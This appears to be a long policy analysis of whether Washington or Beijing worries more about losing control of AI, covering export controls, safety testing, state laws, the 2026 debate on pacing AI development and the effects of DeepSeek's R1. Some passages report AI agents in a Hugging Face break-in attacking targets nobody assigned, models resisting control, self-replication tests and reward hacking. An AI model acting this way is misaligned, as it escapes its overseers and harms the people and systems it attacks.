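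China's draft export controls still leave room for open models. They exempt technology that is already public and provide for automatic licences for open-source exports. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rule takes effect. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the controls as a proposal on 3 December 2026, but exporters already have to register. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October, according to a social media account linked to state television and cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

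Companies have nevertheless changed what they release. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking abilities of new models, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship. Alibaba may also have had commercial reasons. A company that runs every full copy of a model can shut it down, so a rule against misuse could also make loss of control easier to contain.

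### Testing by the American government

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The institute tested models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology. Its first director resigned soon after Trump took office. The Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, but Singer and colleagues write that it kept many of its main functions. Sheehan writes in his article on Trump's order that the center's staff have worked directly with OpenAI and Anthropic on sophisticated tests for security risks. Such tests are partly relevant to loss of control, because a system that can hack is better able to escape, but they don't show whether a model would use that skill against its operators.

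Trump's order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary programme in which the government can test powerful new models thirty days before their release. The order responded to the hacking abilities of models such as Anthropic's Mythos. An earlier version had allowed ninety days, but Trump cancelled its signing ceremony a few hours beforehand, telling reporters that America was leading China and he did not want to "get in the way of that lead".

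Trump did sign an order two weeks later, so he took the danger seriously enough to overcome some of his reluctance. But he cut the testing period by two-thirds and left companies free to refuse. The White House accord that companies signed in September is also voluntary. Sheehan wrote in June that it was still unclear how the tests would work, and that neither version of the order was nearly as burdensome as China's rules.

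The June 2026 restriction on foreign access to Anthropic's models was also a security measure. It may keep a powerful hacking tool from a rival, but it did not require anyone to check whether the models would obey the people still allowed to use them.

### California and New York

The strictest American rules on loss of control come from the states. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control. The plan must explain how they test for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find them. Developers must report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury within 24 hours, and face fines of up to $1 million for violations. New York's law is nearly identical, but gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents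 and sets fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

California's law is the only measure described here that is binding, in force and written partly to prevent a severe loss of control. Its fines are small for companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and developers largely choose their own thresholds. Still, a company breaks the law if it publishes a plan and then ignores it.

These laws are evidence of concern among state leaders in California and New York more than among federal leaders. Zhang and colleagues note that Trump issued an order against state AI laws in December 2025, but generally cannot override them without Congress. The laws also leave a gap in the new incident channel with Beijing, because California's developers report to the state, while federal officials would have to warn China.

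### Money and staff

Britain has the clearest example of a well-funded public testing body, an institute that started with £50 million a year (about $68 million) and more than 100 full-time staff. The Chinese association appears to have no budget, but its members pay for safety research themselves, so comparing the two budgets understates China's effort.

The American figures that Singer and colleagues give are for work with other countries, not for the budget of the American testing centre. The United States had promised $11 million to an international network of safety institutes, and $3.8 million of that was to come through the US Agency for International Development. The Trump administration then gutted the agency, which put that share in doubt.

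Ranking Washington and Beijing on these numbers would mean comparing a foreign aid pledge with an association that relies on its members. A fair ranking would require each government's annual spending on tests and research about loss of control, including grants to universities and state laboratories. It would also have to exclude what Chinese regulators spend on checking political content, which would greatly inflate China's total.

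### What regulation reveals about concern

China has more than half a dozen binding national regulations on AI, and the American federal government has nothing comparable. But the Chinese government also closely regulates news, search engines and social media, and would have regulated chatbots even if nobody had ever thought of runaway AI, so the difference doesn't show that it worries more about losing control of AI.

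China's requirement that AI be tested before release is weak evidence that its government is seriously worried about loss of control, because an unworried government would probably require tests anyway to censor chatbots. Suppose an observer starts out thinking it equally likely that the government is or isn't worried, and puts the probability that it would require tests at 95 per cent if it is worried and 90 per cent if it isn't. Learning that China requires tests should then raise the observer's estimate that the government is worried from 50 per cent to only 51.

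Now suppose a worried American government would have a 60 per cent chance of keeping a federal testing centre, and an unworried one a 20 per cent chance. Learning that the centre survived would raise the estimate for Washington to 75 per cent. This result depends heavily on the figure for an unworried government. If security agencies wanted the centre anyway, to study hacking tools, that figure might be 50 per cent, and the estimate would be only 55. These probabilities are invented, but they show why a rule or an institution is weak evidence of concern when a government had other good reasons to create it.

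Light regulation is an equally poor guide to how carefully developers test their models. Siddiqui and colleagues compared documents up to mid-2024 and found that American laboratories tested for dangerous abilities, while Chinese laboratories acknowledged the practice but had not adopted it systematically. Zhang and colleagues cite a Concordia AI survey in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication without publishing the results. A model from a lightly regulated American company may therefore have gone through more tests for loss of control than a Chinese model that passed every required check.

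That testing is better evidence of how seriously American companies take the risk than of how seriously the American government does, and a company can change its policy. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Eight of the twenty companies that signed an international safety pledge in Seoul, including all three Chinese signatories, have not published the plans they promised.

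Neither Beijing nor Washington has adopted a rule that only concern about losing control of AI would explain. Such a rule would be the best evidence that a government takes the risk seriously. For example, it could forbid a company to use a powerful model, even in its own laboratory, until outside testers had confirmed that people could shut it down. That would do nothing for censorship and would slow the companies that each government wants to win.

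## How each side answered calls to slow down

In the summer of 2026, people inside the leading American AI companies began asking for something close to such a rule. They wanted AI development to go slowly enough for safety work to keep up, a policy they called pacing. Both governments prize speed, so their answers are evidence of how each elite ranks loss of control against its other aims. The test was uneven because the best-known proposal asked much more of China than of the United States.

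### The letter and the essay

At the end of July, just after the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories signed an open letter, according to *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026). By mid-September, nearly 1,400 had signed. They warned of "a real risk" that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it, and urged the American government to back international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) points out that the signatories did not say how to do this. They mainly asked for tools, such as ways to verify that a company has slowed down. Scott Singer warns in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer,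 2026) that the science of verification is at an early stage.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in an essay on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and in the Hugging Face attack, a swarm of agents had hit targets that nobody had given them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. He thought the pause that others had proposed in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling strong models from the weak ones of the time. But he argued that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger.

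His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, which Anthropic promised to do even if its rivals did not. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four possible levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that he considered a full pause unlikely.

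Amodei also wrote that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese ones, and that democracies should therefore keep that lead "as large as possible". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wanted to do this through tighter controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and action against unauthorised distillation, in which one company trains its model on the outputs of another's. Under this plan, American companies would slow down somewhat but stay ahead, while China would face the chip controls at the start and be asked to join an agreement later, when it was further behind.

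### What Americans answered

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had rejected a pause four days before the essay appeared. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said. On 15 September, House Speaker Mike Johnson made the same argument against a moratorium and added that AI companies could regulate themselves, Global Times reported, citing Reuters. By then, Trump had dismissed the warnings altogether. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment thought Congress was unlikely to act in time, and said some people believe the president could use antitrust law to stop companies from agreeing to slow down together.

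The administration had already held back some American models. The Center for American Progress, which favours pacing, describes what amounts to a secret licensing system. By its account, export controls took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. These were security measures, but they show that the government will delay American companies' releases when it thinks a particular danger is close.

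Company heads were far more willing to slow down, at least in public. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported Amodei within days, and Altman said OpenAI would let in outside evaluators too. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training after the summer's incidents, but had largely restarted it after strengthening their safeguards. In later essays, Altman and Amodei said their companies had slowed internal development in recent months, and Altman said this had put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which relays a report in the *South China Morning Post*. If true, this is a rare example of leaders making a sacrifice because of the risk, though the only evidence for it is the companies' own word.

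*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Amodei welcomed the new incident channel with Beijing but wanted to maintain export controls. He also called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build it first. The best-known American advocate of slowing down therefore agrees with Bessent in rejecting a complete halt.

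Some members of Congress wanted to do more than the White House did, and several demanded hearings. Senator Bernie Sanders had become the most prominent politician warning about the technology. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast recorded in September, the writer Jasmine Sun credited him with persuading much of the American left that AI risk was not a marketing trick. She thought popular anger about data centres had merged with fear of rogue agents, and the guests were amazed that Sanders and the conservative broadcaster Tucker Carlson were on the same side. No federal law had resulted by early December.

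Many Americans distrusted the call to slow down because it came from Anthropic. Dave Karpf, a critic of technology companies, agreed that a commercial race was likely to produce the worst outcomes but objected to letting the industry police itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares on the promise of a $30 trillion market. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, found readers at both extremes, some calling the essay a ploy to promote the share sale and others complaining that pacing was nowhere near enough. Nathan Lambert, another guest on the podcast, raised the practical objection that nobody can measure the frontier whose pace is supposed to be limited.

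### What Chinese officials and commentators answered

Asked about the essay on 14 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only hamper AI governance. Yet within about 24 hours, TC260 had released the third edition of its framework, and the ministry had cited that framework in its own warning about runaway AI.

State media focused on Amodei's motives. A *Global Times* commentary called the essay a "Cold War script", and *China Daily* called the proposal a "self-serving bid for profit". The experts *Global Times* interviewed argued that the American quarrel over slowing down was less real than it looked, since both camps wanted to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, said a leader who finds it hard to stay ahead naturally wants everyone else to slow down, and predicted that no company would slow down.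 Li Yong, of a Chinese trade association, thought the companies needed a face-saving excuse because their huge investments had not given them an overwhelming edge. Zhou Mi, of a commerce research institute, blamed a habit of zero-sum thinking, in which Americans expect others to treat them as they would treat others. None of the three is an AI scientist, and none discusses in the article whether AI could escape control.

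Other Chinese answers came with conditions. Shortly before Amodei's essay, China Central Television published a post that many analysts read as Beijing's terms for the September talks. It called for distinguishing real security threats from technological competition, and for joint testing and possible regulation of capabilities that could cause serious harm. It also insisted that Washington first show that its rules bind American companies, for instance by auditing Anthropic. The Center for American Progress considered this last condition largely met, because state attorneys general were already investigating OpenAI and an Illinois law will require independent audits from 2028. That assessment is generous, since Beijing was asking about the federal government.

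Liu Chong, who works at a state security think tank, made the most specific Chinese proposal. He suggested that the two countries agree on common terms for AI risks and on graded levels of response, including the point at which training should slow down or halt. This is a form of pacing, but it depends on evidence of danger rather than on either country's lead. The shared threshold would apply equally to the country in front and the country behind, which would avoid a weakness of Amodei's plan. Liu was not announcing policy, but his proposal shows that a Chinese security expert can publicly discuss halting AI training without treating the idea as an American trick.

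Three senior advisers discussed calls to slow AI development at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026). "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who had lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018. He saw no reason to restrict progress over any single worry, but accepted limits on systems that might exceed their original design or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said evidence and market forces should set the pace, rather than powerful people with vested interests. He pointed to civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation, and wanted companies to be required to report incidents. Xue Lan, the moderator, warned that the makers of a leading model may not know in advance when it will cross the limits set for it.

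According to the same Free Press Journal account, the panellists agreed that the industry is already dealing with recursive self-improvement. In 2024 Gao described artificial general intelligence as a distant possibility. If he now accepts that AI is helping to build its successors, he has moved closer to Amodei's view of the danger, though not of the remedy. Gao's exception for systems that rewrite their own goals is also closer to the fear of losing control than anything in Beijing's official replies to the essay.

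### Sheehan and Zhuang's study

Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment published the most careful account of the Chinese reaction on 19 November 2026. They examined foreign ministry statements, state media editorials, and coverage in China's wider technology and business press, and drew on conversations with members of the country's AI policy community. They used these sources to compare three groups.

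The Chinese state was the most hostile, but Sheehan and Zhuang found that its objections were overwhelmingly to the way Amodei and others talk about China and only touched on pacing. State editorials described his plan as holding Chinese companies back with export controls, then using the resulting lead to design global rules without China. They also accused American companies and security officials of smearing China to justify other aims, including reckless spending and regulations that keep out smaller American rivals. Sheehan and Zhuang consider the response predictable because, in their view, the Chinese Communist Party will always answer an attack on itself before the policy proposal that comes with it.

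They support this by comparing reactions over time. In June and July, Altman, Anthropic executives and the employees who signed the letter all said that safety might require slower development. Mainstream Chinese media gave these remarks some coverage, but no official statement or major policy debate followed. The official attacks began only after an essay that named the Chinese Communist Party as the reason to keep a lead. The comparison is suggestive, but the essay differed in more than its wording. It was also much bigger news, and the foreign ministry had to comment on it because a reporter asked.

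Much of the coverage in China's technology and business press was fairly factual, tracking which American executives supported pacing AI development and describing the rival camps. Sheehan and Zhuang found more scepticism than rejection across the wider technology and policy community. Many sceptics questioned Amodei's motives, while others doubted that anyone could make a slowdown work. Karpf and Lambert make the same complaints, and Sheehan and Zhuang conclude that the Chinese reaction mirrors the American one.

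The third group, some influential members of the policy community, told Sheehan and Zhuang of growing concern about frontier risks and of interest in pacing as one response. The two stress that the wider community is "in no way embracing pacing". They think the difference between scepticism and rejection matters for policy, presumably because new evidence or better terms can persuade a sceptic.

Anyone can check their evidence for the state's position by reading the editorials. Their evidence about influential advisers matters more for the concern gap, but it is weaker. It comes from conversations that outsiders can't examine, "some" could mean a handful of people, and advisers who talk to foreigners may not be typical. But Liu's public proposal and Xue's public warning in Hong Kong support the same conclusion.

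Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI similarly told *The Guardian* that there was more common ground than people might assume between Amodei and the Chinese government. According to The News International, he pointed out that the new TC260 framework covers autonomous agents, cyber threats from frontier models and recursive self-improvement, which are also Amodei's main worries. Their remedies differ, however, because the framework is voluntary and Amodei wants enforceable limits on the speed of AI development.

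### What a refusal can show

Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said Beijing sees the American calls to slow down as an attempt to lock in the US advantage, according to the Greek news site Enikos. Anthropic had given Chinese officials reason to suspect this motive. In an earlier paper about AI leadership in 2028, it wrote that stricter export controls and action against distillation might "lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China.

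Even a very frightened government could turn down such an offer. Suppose a Chinese official puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent, but thinks nine-tenths of that danger comes from American laboratories because they are ahead. If China alone stopped all frontier work, the chance would fall only to 9 per cent, and China would have given up its hope of catching up. If American companies slow down on their own, as Amodei's first two steps would have them do, the official benefits whether or not Beijing agrees to anything, so he loses little by refusing. The figures are made up, but the Center for American Progress thinks Beijing probably does see a reckless American laboratory as the greatest source of danger. Kendra Schaefer says in Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that China takes the risk seriously but won't accept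 that its own progress is the problem.

The same reasoning makes Washington's refusals harder to reconcile with concern about losing control. An American official who believed that most of the danger came from American laboratories could remove most of it by slowing them down, without any help from Beijing. To refuse anyway, he would have to doubt the danger or think a Chinese victory nearly as bad. Bessent appears to hold the second view, since he has said that if China took the lead "nothing else would matter". An official who cites China when refusing to slow down may therefore still be very worried about losing control, but only if he has a comparable fear of China.

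That fear depends partly on the claim that China would pull ahead if America slowed, which ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes. The article estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American laboratories held back new models for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have less to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on American computing power would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. Sheehan told Thompson that the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would be better off if both held back but neither dares to go first. But he doubts that superintelligence would give its owner permanent dominance, and says nuclear specialists also struggle to believe it. Bessent may be sincere but mistaken.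 The Americans whom Qian asked could not say how large a lead would be enough.

A mathematical model of two competitors, by researchers at the university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, shows why a refusal is so ambiguous. The New Indian Express summarises it. The outcome depends on the gap between the two sides, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control, and uncertainty about whether there is any prize at all. Four situations can result:

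| Situation | The leader | The laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Pauses | Pauses |
| Trust | Would rather pause, but fears being cheated | Would rather pause, but fears being cheated |
| Subversion | Pauses | Speeds up to catch the leader |
| Preemption | Races | Races |

A Chinese refusal could occur in any of the last three situations. In "Trust", both governments want to stop but neither can rely on the other to do so. In "Subversion", the laggard refuses because it does not think a catastrophe would harm it enough. The columnist who summarises the model reads Amodei's essay as assuming Subversion, and notes that in the model this situation ends when the laggard fears catastrophe more, not when it gets fewer chips. On that reading, American briefings about the Hugging Face attack would do more to change Beijing's mind than more export controls would.

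Two arguments count against giving Beijing the benefit of the doubt. Hanania, in *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?*, asks why a state so ready to use force against potential harms has not already tried to slow AI research. China could restrain its own laboratories without a treaty. Chan argues that Beijing thinks the danger is still far off. If he is right, Beijing refused because it sees little urgency, and it would refuse a fairer offer too.

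The reasons people give help distinguish these explanations. State media objected to the terms, which doesn't show how worried they are. In Hong Kong, Gao rejected a general slowdown on the ground that development comes first, and that reason would hold even if Washington dropped its chip controls. Johnson's remark that companies can regulate themselves is similar evidence on the American side, since someone who greatly feared losing control of AI would probably not leave regulation to the firms racing to build it. A better test would be an offer that asked both countries for the same sacrifice, perhaps along the lines Liu suggested, but neither government is known to have made one.

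Singer thinks Beijing's position reflects geopolitics more than a permanent stance, and that it may change as Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Outsiders might not learn of such a change quickly. Schaefer thinks a major security incident could make Beijing reconsider how freely it lets companies release open models, but judging by its handling of COVID-19, she expects it would close itself off and not share what had happened.

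## Whether DeepSeek's January 2025 releases caused the shift

Many accounts of how American and Chinese attitudes to AI risk came to differ start with DeepSeek, a small Hangzhou company connected to a hedge fund. In January 2025 it released a model close to the best American ones. Within a month Vance was playing down safety in Paris, and Xi had met DeepSeek's founder. In a Carnegie Endowment paper of July 2025, Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan date a new era of Chinese AI policy from the release. To have caused the supposed reversal, the release would have to explain both a fall in concern in Washington and a rise in Beijing. The dates show that it could explain little of either change.

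### What DeepSeek released

On 20 January DeepSeek published R1, a "reasoning" model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek (2025) claimed in its release note that R1 performed as well as OpenAI's reasoning model, o1. It also published six smaller models derived from R1, under a licence that lets anyone copy, adapt and sell them.

Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, writes in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) that the benchmark scores mostly support the claim about performance. R1 roughly equalled OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text), while OpenAI charged $60 for the preview version of o1.

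The training method was also unusual. The company's technical paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes an experimental version called R1-Zero that learned to reason without human-written examples of reasoning. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and a program gave each one a reward based mainly on whether the final result was correct. The training system then scored each answer against the others:

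score = (reward − average reward of the 16) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Training adjusted the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. If four of sixteen answers earned a reward of 1 and the rest earned 0, each correct answer would score about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. It also began to check and revise its own work, though nobody had explicitly taught it to.

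That paper could trouble someone worried about loss of control. DeepSeek had given its model new abilities by rewarding results without constraining how the model reasoned. DeepSeek's researchers also warn that prolonged training with a model-based reward may lead to "reward hacking", in which a system learns to score well without doing what its makers want.

The best-known official reactions were about data, loyalty and intellectual property rather than loss of control. The US Navy banned DeepSeek's app on "security and ethical" grounds, and Australia's government raised concerns about its own staff using it, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). David Sacks said there was substantial evidence that DeepSeek had trained its models on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

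### Why the reaction took a week

Specialists noticed R1 immediately, but public attention peaked on 27 January, the date *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) uses for its study of the episode. By then DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American app store. Taboga notes that share prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after the first figures on the app's popularity and outside analyses of the model had circulated.

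Investors reacted more to the claims about cost than to the model's abilities. If DeepSeek could train a leading model for a few million dollars, American companies might need far fewer chips than analysts had assumed. Shares in Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, fell 17 per cent in a day, wiping out nearly $600 billion in market value, while the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell only 1.5 per cent.

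Quartz reported that the most widely quoted cost, $5.6 million, was for a model DeepSeek had released in December, not for R1, which DeepSeek then built on that model. The sum excluded earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek later put the computing cost of R1's additional reinforcement learning at about $294,000. These figures came mostly from the company, and Taboga notes that later analyses raised doubts about them. He also warns that other news, including company earnings, affected prices that week.

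The number that frightened investors had therefore been public for about a month. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* argues that people overstated DeepSeek's technical advance, and that the talk of a "Sputnik moment" showed how complacent many Americans had been about China. On that view, R1 had a large effect partly because many Americans had expected little of China.

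The delay helps test cause and effect, because nothing either government did before 24 January can have been a response to the market shock.

| Date in 2025 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January | Trump takes office and revokes Biden's AI order | DeepSeek releases R1 |
| 21 January | Trump announces Stargate, a private AI investment project | Ding Xuexiang speaks at Davos |
| 23 January | Trump signs a replacement order and asks for a plan within 180 days | |
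| 27 January | Nvidia falls 17 per cent; that evening Trump calls DeepSeek a "wake-up call" | DeepSeek's app leads Apple's American store |
| 11 February | Vance speaks at the Paris summit | China launches its AI safety association on the sidelines of the summit |
| 17 February | | Xi meets technology executives, including DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng |

### Washington had already decided

Trump had promised to revoke Biden's order more than a year before R1's release. At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, he said he would cancel it "on Day One" (The Washington Times, 2024). The Republican Party put the pledge in its platform the following July (Fortune, 2024). Trump kept the pledge within hours of taking office by signing Executive Order 14148 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025), which revoked a batch of Biden's measures.

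R1 came out the same day, and some commentators suggested that DeepSeek had timed it to embarrass the new president. Even if they were right, R1 would not explain the revocation.

The replacement order also came before the shock. By the time Trump signed it on 23 January, agencies had already frozen work on Biden's AI policies, according to Eric Gastfriend of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, quoted in Fortune (2025). Trump seems to have learned of DeepSeek's achievement after signing the order. On 27 January he said he had been reading about a Chinese company's cheaper method "over the last couple of days", Business Standard reported.

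Talk of a race with China is older still. The day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America must win "the AI War". Transformer also reports that some Biden officials had believed the first country to build human-level AI would gain permanent dominance, and that this belief shaped their controls on chip exports. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) finds an early sign of the move away from safety at the Seoul summit of May 2024, where governments added innovation to the agenda.

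Biden's record also suggests that a stronger sense of competition need not reduce concern about safety. His administration restricted China's access to chips while requiring American companies to report their safety tests. DeepSeek could have made Trump's officials more competitive without making them less worried about losing control of AI.

DeepSeek gave opponents of regulation a new argument. Sacks said R1 showed that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's order. In his view, the order had held back American companies without regard to whether China would hold back its own. Sacks was defending a decision Trump had already carried out. In his "wake-up call" speech, Trump also said that a cheaper method could be "very much a positive development" because companies would spend less for the same result, The Hill reported.

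DeepSeek may have had more influence on the July Action Plan than on the order of 23 January. Gastfriend called the order a "placeholder" until the administration had a full strategy, so much of the plan was presumably still undecided when the markets fell, and lobbyists had six months to cite DeepSeek. But AP (2025) reported that the plan adopted many ideas from technology lobbyists and from investors who had backed Trump's campaign, and both groups had wanted lighter regulation before anyone in Washington was discussing DeepSeek.

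Vance's Paris speech is similarly ambiguous, since he gave it two weeks after the shock. But Fortune had already reported during the 2024 campaign that his ties to Silicon Valley figures who wanted to limit AI regulation influenced his views. Drafts from before and after 27 January would show whether DeepSeek changed the speech. Without them, it is plausible that DeepSeek led Vance to emphasize competition more, but not that it changed his mind about safety.

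### China's safety language came first too

The main Chinese texts on AI safety also predate R1. The party called for AI safety oversight in July 2024, in September TC260 described AI seizing control from humans, and 17 companies signed a safety pledge in December. Ding gave his Davos speech the day after R1's release and six days before the market fall. Senior Chinese officials read prepared texts, so he was probably not responding to either event.

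The founders of the China AI Safety and Development Association had been working towards such a body long before DeepSeek became famous, although its appearance three weeks after R1 makes it look more like a response. Singer and colleagues trace the association to a small group of scientists who began to worry about AI safety in the late 2010s, and to efforts that followed the Bletchley summit of 2023.

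DeepSeek could still have changed how much weight Chinese leaders gave to safety afterwards. Analysts have proposed two effects, which point in opposite directions.

### New confidence

Singer and Sheehan argue that Beijing regulates AI in a cycle. When China's leaders feel technologically weak, they loosen control to promote growth, and when they feel strong, they tighten it. Between 2020 and 2022, when Chinese companies led the world in facial recognition and the economy had rebounded from the first lockdowns, the government fined the online retailer Alibaba $2.8 billion and wrote its first rules on algorithms. Then ChatGPT showed that China had fallen behind, just as growth slowed sharply. In April 2023, regulators proposed requiring companies to guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and everything their chatbots produced. After scholars and companies objected, regulators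 softened the rule within three months. They also delayed plans for a comprehensive AI law.

On this theory, R1 should have made Beijing more willing to regulate, because it restored confidence in Chinese technology. But the economy, which had previously strengthened and weakened along with that confidence, remained weak. Singer and Sheehan therefore saw early signs of tightening but did not predict how far it would go.

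Officials in DeepSeek's home province reportedly screened investors before they could meet its managers and told recruiters not to approach its staff. Some employees reportedly handed over their passports. In March 2025 regulators adopted rules on labelling AI-generated content. They also planned a digital identity system that would give the state more data about internet users.

These measures all increase the party's control over companies, people or information, but none would make an AI system easier to shut down. "Control" in Singer and Sheehan's cycle means political control, which Beijing tightened in the crackdown of 2020 to 2022 without addressing runaway AI. Work on the labelling rules had also probably begun before R1, because seven weeks is little time to write a national regulation.

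The cycle also doesn't fit the early safety documents well. The party's decision and TC260's first framework came out in 2024, when China still felt behind and, according to the theory, should have been putting growth first. Singer and Sheehan partly explain this by pointing to international discussions, through which Chinese experts with government connections had begun to raise the issue of losing human control. This explanation is good, but it doesn't depend on China's confidence or on DeepSeek.

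### New enthusiasm

The other proposed effect is that DeepSeek's success made Chinese leaders so eager to use AI that they gave safety a lower priority. Singer and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that Beijing had increasingly treated AI as an engine of economic growth since R1's release, and questioned whether it was pursuing safety with equal rigour.

State-owned companies and local governments hurried to adopt DeepSeek's models, some despite heavy debts. Doctors used the models to help plan treatment, and officials used them to look for missing people. Private investors were less enthusiastic, and venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter of 2025 from a year earlier. In August the government published its AI Plus plan, which aims to bring AI into 70 per cent of six key areas by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, according to American Affairs. R1 probably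 made this campaign faster and easier, because provinces could build on a free model instead of training their own. But Chinese leaders had announced the campaign in 2024, before R1's release.

Safety stayed on the agenda. Xi's April warning to the Politburo, TC260's new principle on preventing loss of control and the October amendments to the Cybersecurity Law all came after R1, but each was either general or voluntary. By the end of the year, Chinese officials had set numerical targets for AI adoption but no binding requirement to test whether a model might escape control.

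Both effects therefore appear in 2025. Beijing became more protective of its leading AI company and more eager to use the company's products. It also wrote more about loss of control, but the same committees and experts were continuing work they had begun before DeepSeek's January releases.

### If DeepSeek had released nothing

Without R1, Trump would still have revoked Biden's AI order, signed a replacement and asked for an AI plan. Vance would probably have given much the same speech. In China, Ding would still have given his speech, the AI safety association would still have been set up, and TC260 would probably still have revised its framework. R1 did give American officials a "wake-up call" to cite, and Sacks would have needed a different example without it.

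Another Chinese company might soon have caused a similar shock. After R1's release Amodei argued for export controls on chips, and a Chinese AI engineer wrote a rebuttal that circulated widely among his colleagues. In the translation Geopolitechs published as *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*, the engineer claims that any team with enough money and skill could have reached R1's level in 2024 or 2025, and that DeepSeek "just happened to be the first". If so, the shock would still have come without DeepSeek, only later. Alibaba and Tencent were already developing increasingly sophisticated open models by late 2024, which supports his claim. But he wanted to show that export controls could not stop Chinese progress, so he had a reason to make R1 look inevitable.

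A different company's model might also have caused less alarm in Washington. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was also close to the best American models, but its prices were closer to theirs than R1's had been. The S&P 500 fell 1.5 per cent, as it had in January 2025, but Nvidia fell only 4.6 per cent, while the Chinese AI company Zhipu fell 35.1 per cent. Taboga interprets this as a reaction to a new competitor, whereas R1 had changed investors' estimates of how many chips AI would need. He does not claim to have isolated either effect, and the fighting between the United States and Iran had escalated again during the second episode. Still, the comparison suggests that R1's low cost mattered as much as its Chinese origin, and that an equally capable Chinese model at an ordinary price might not have led an American president to comment within a week.

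DeepSeek may have had a longer-lasting effect on trust. Many of the Chinese engineers and investors whose conversations Geopolitechs reported thought Amodei's argument for export controls was partly right but left out important facts. One complained that Amodei, Altman and other American executives were now taking political sides. Chinese commentators made a similar complaint about Amodei's essay on pacing more than a year and a half later.

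DeepSeek's releases did not trigger the clearest official responses to dangerous AI in 2026. Trump's testing order followed Mythos, and TC260's third framework drew on industry reports of models that resisted control. R1 had shown both governments that a Chinese company could build advanced AI cheaply, which gave them reasons to compete but little new evidence that such systems might escape control.

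## How judgments made since 2017 have held up

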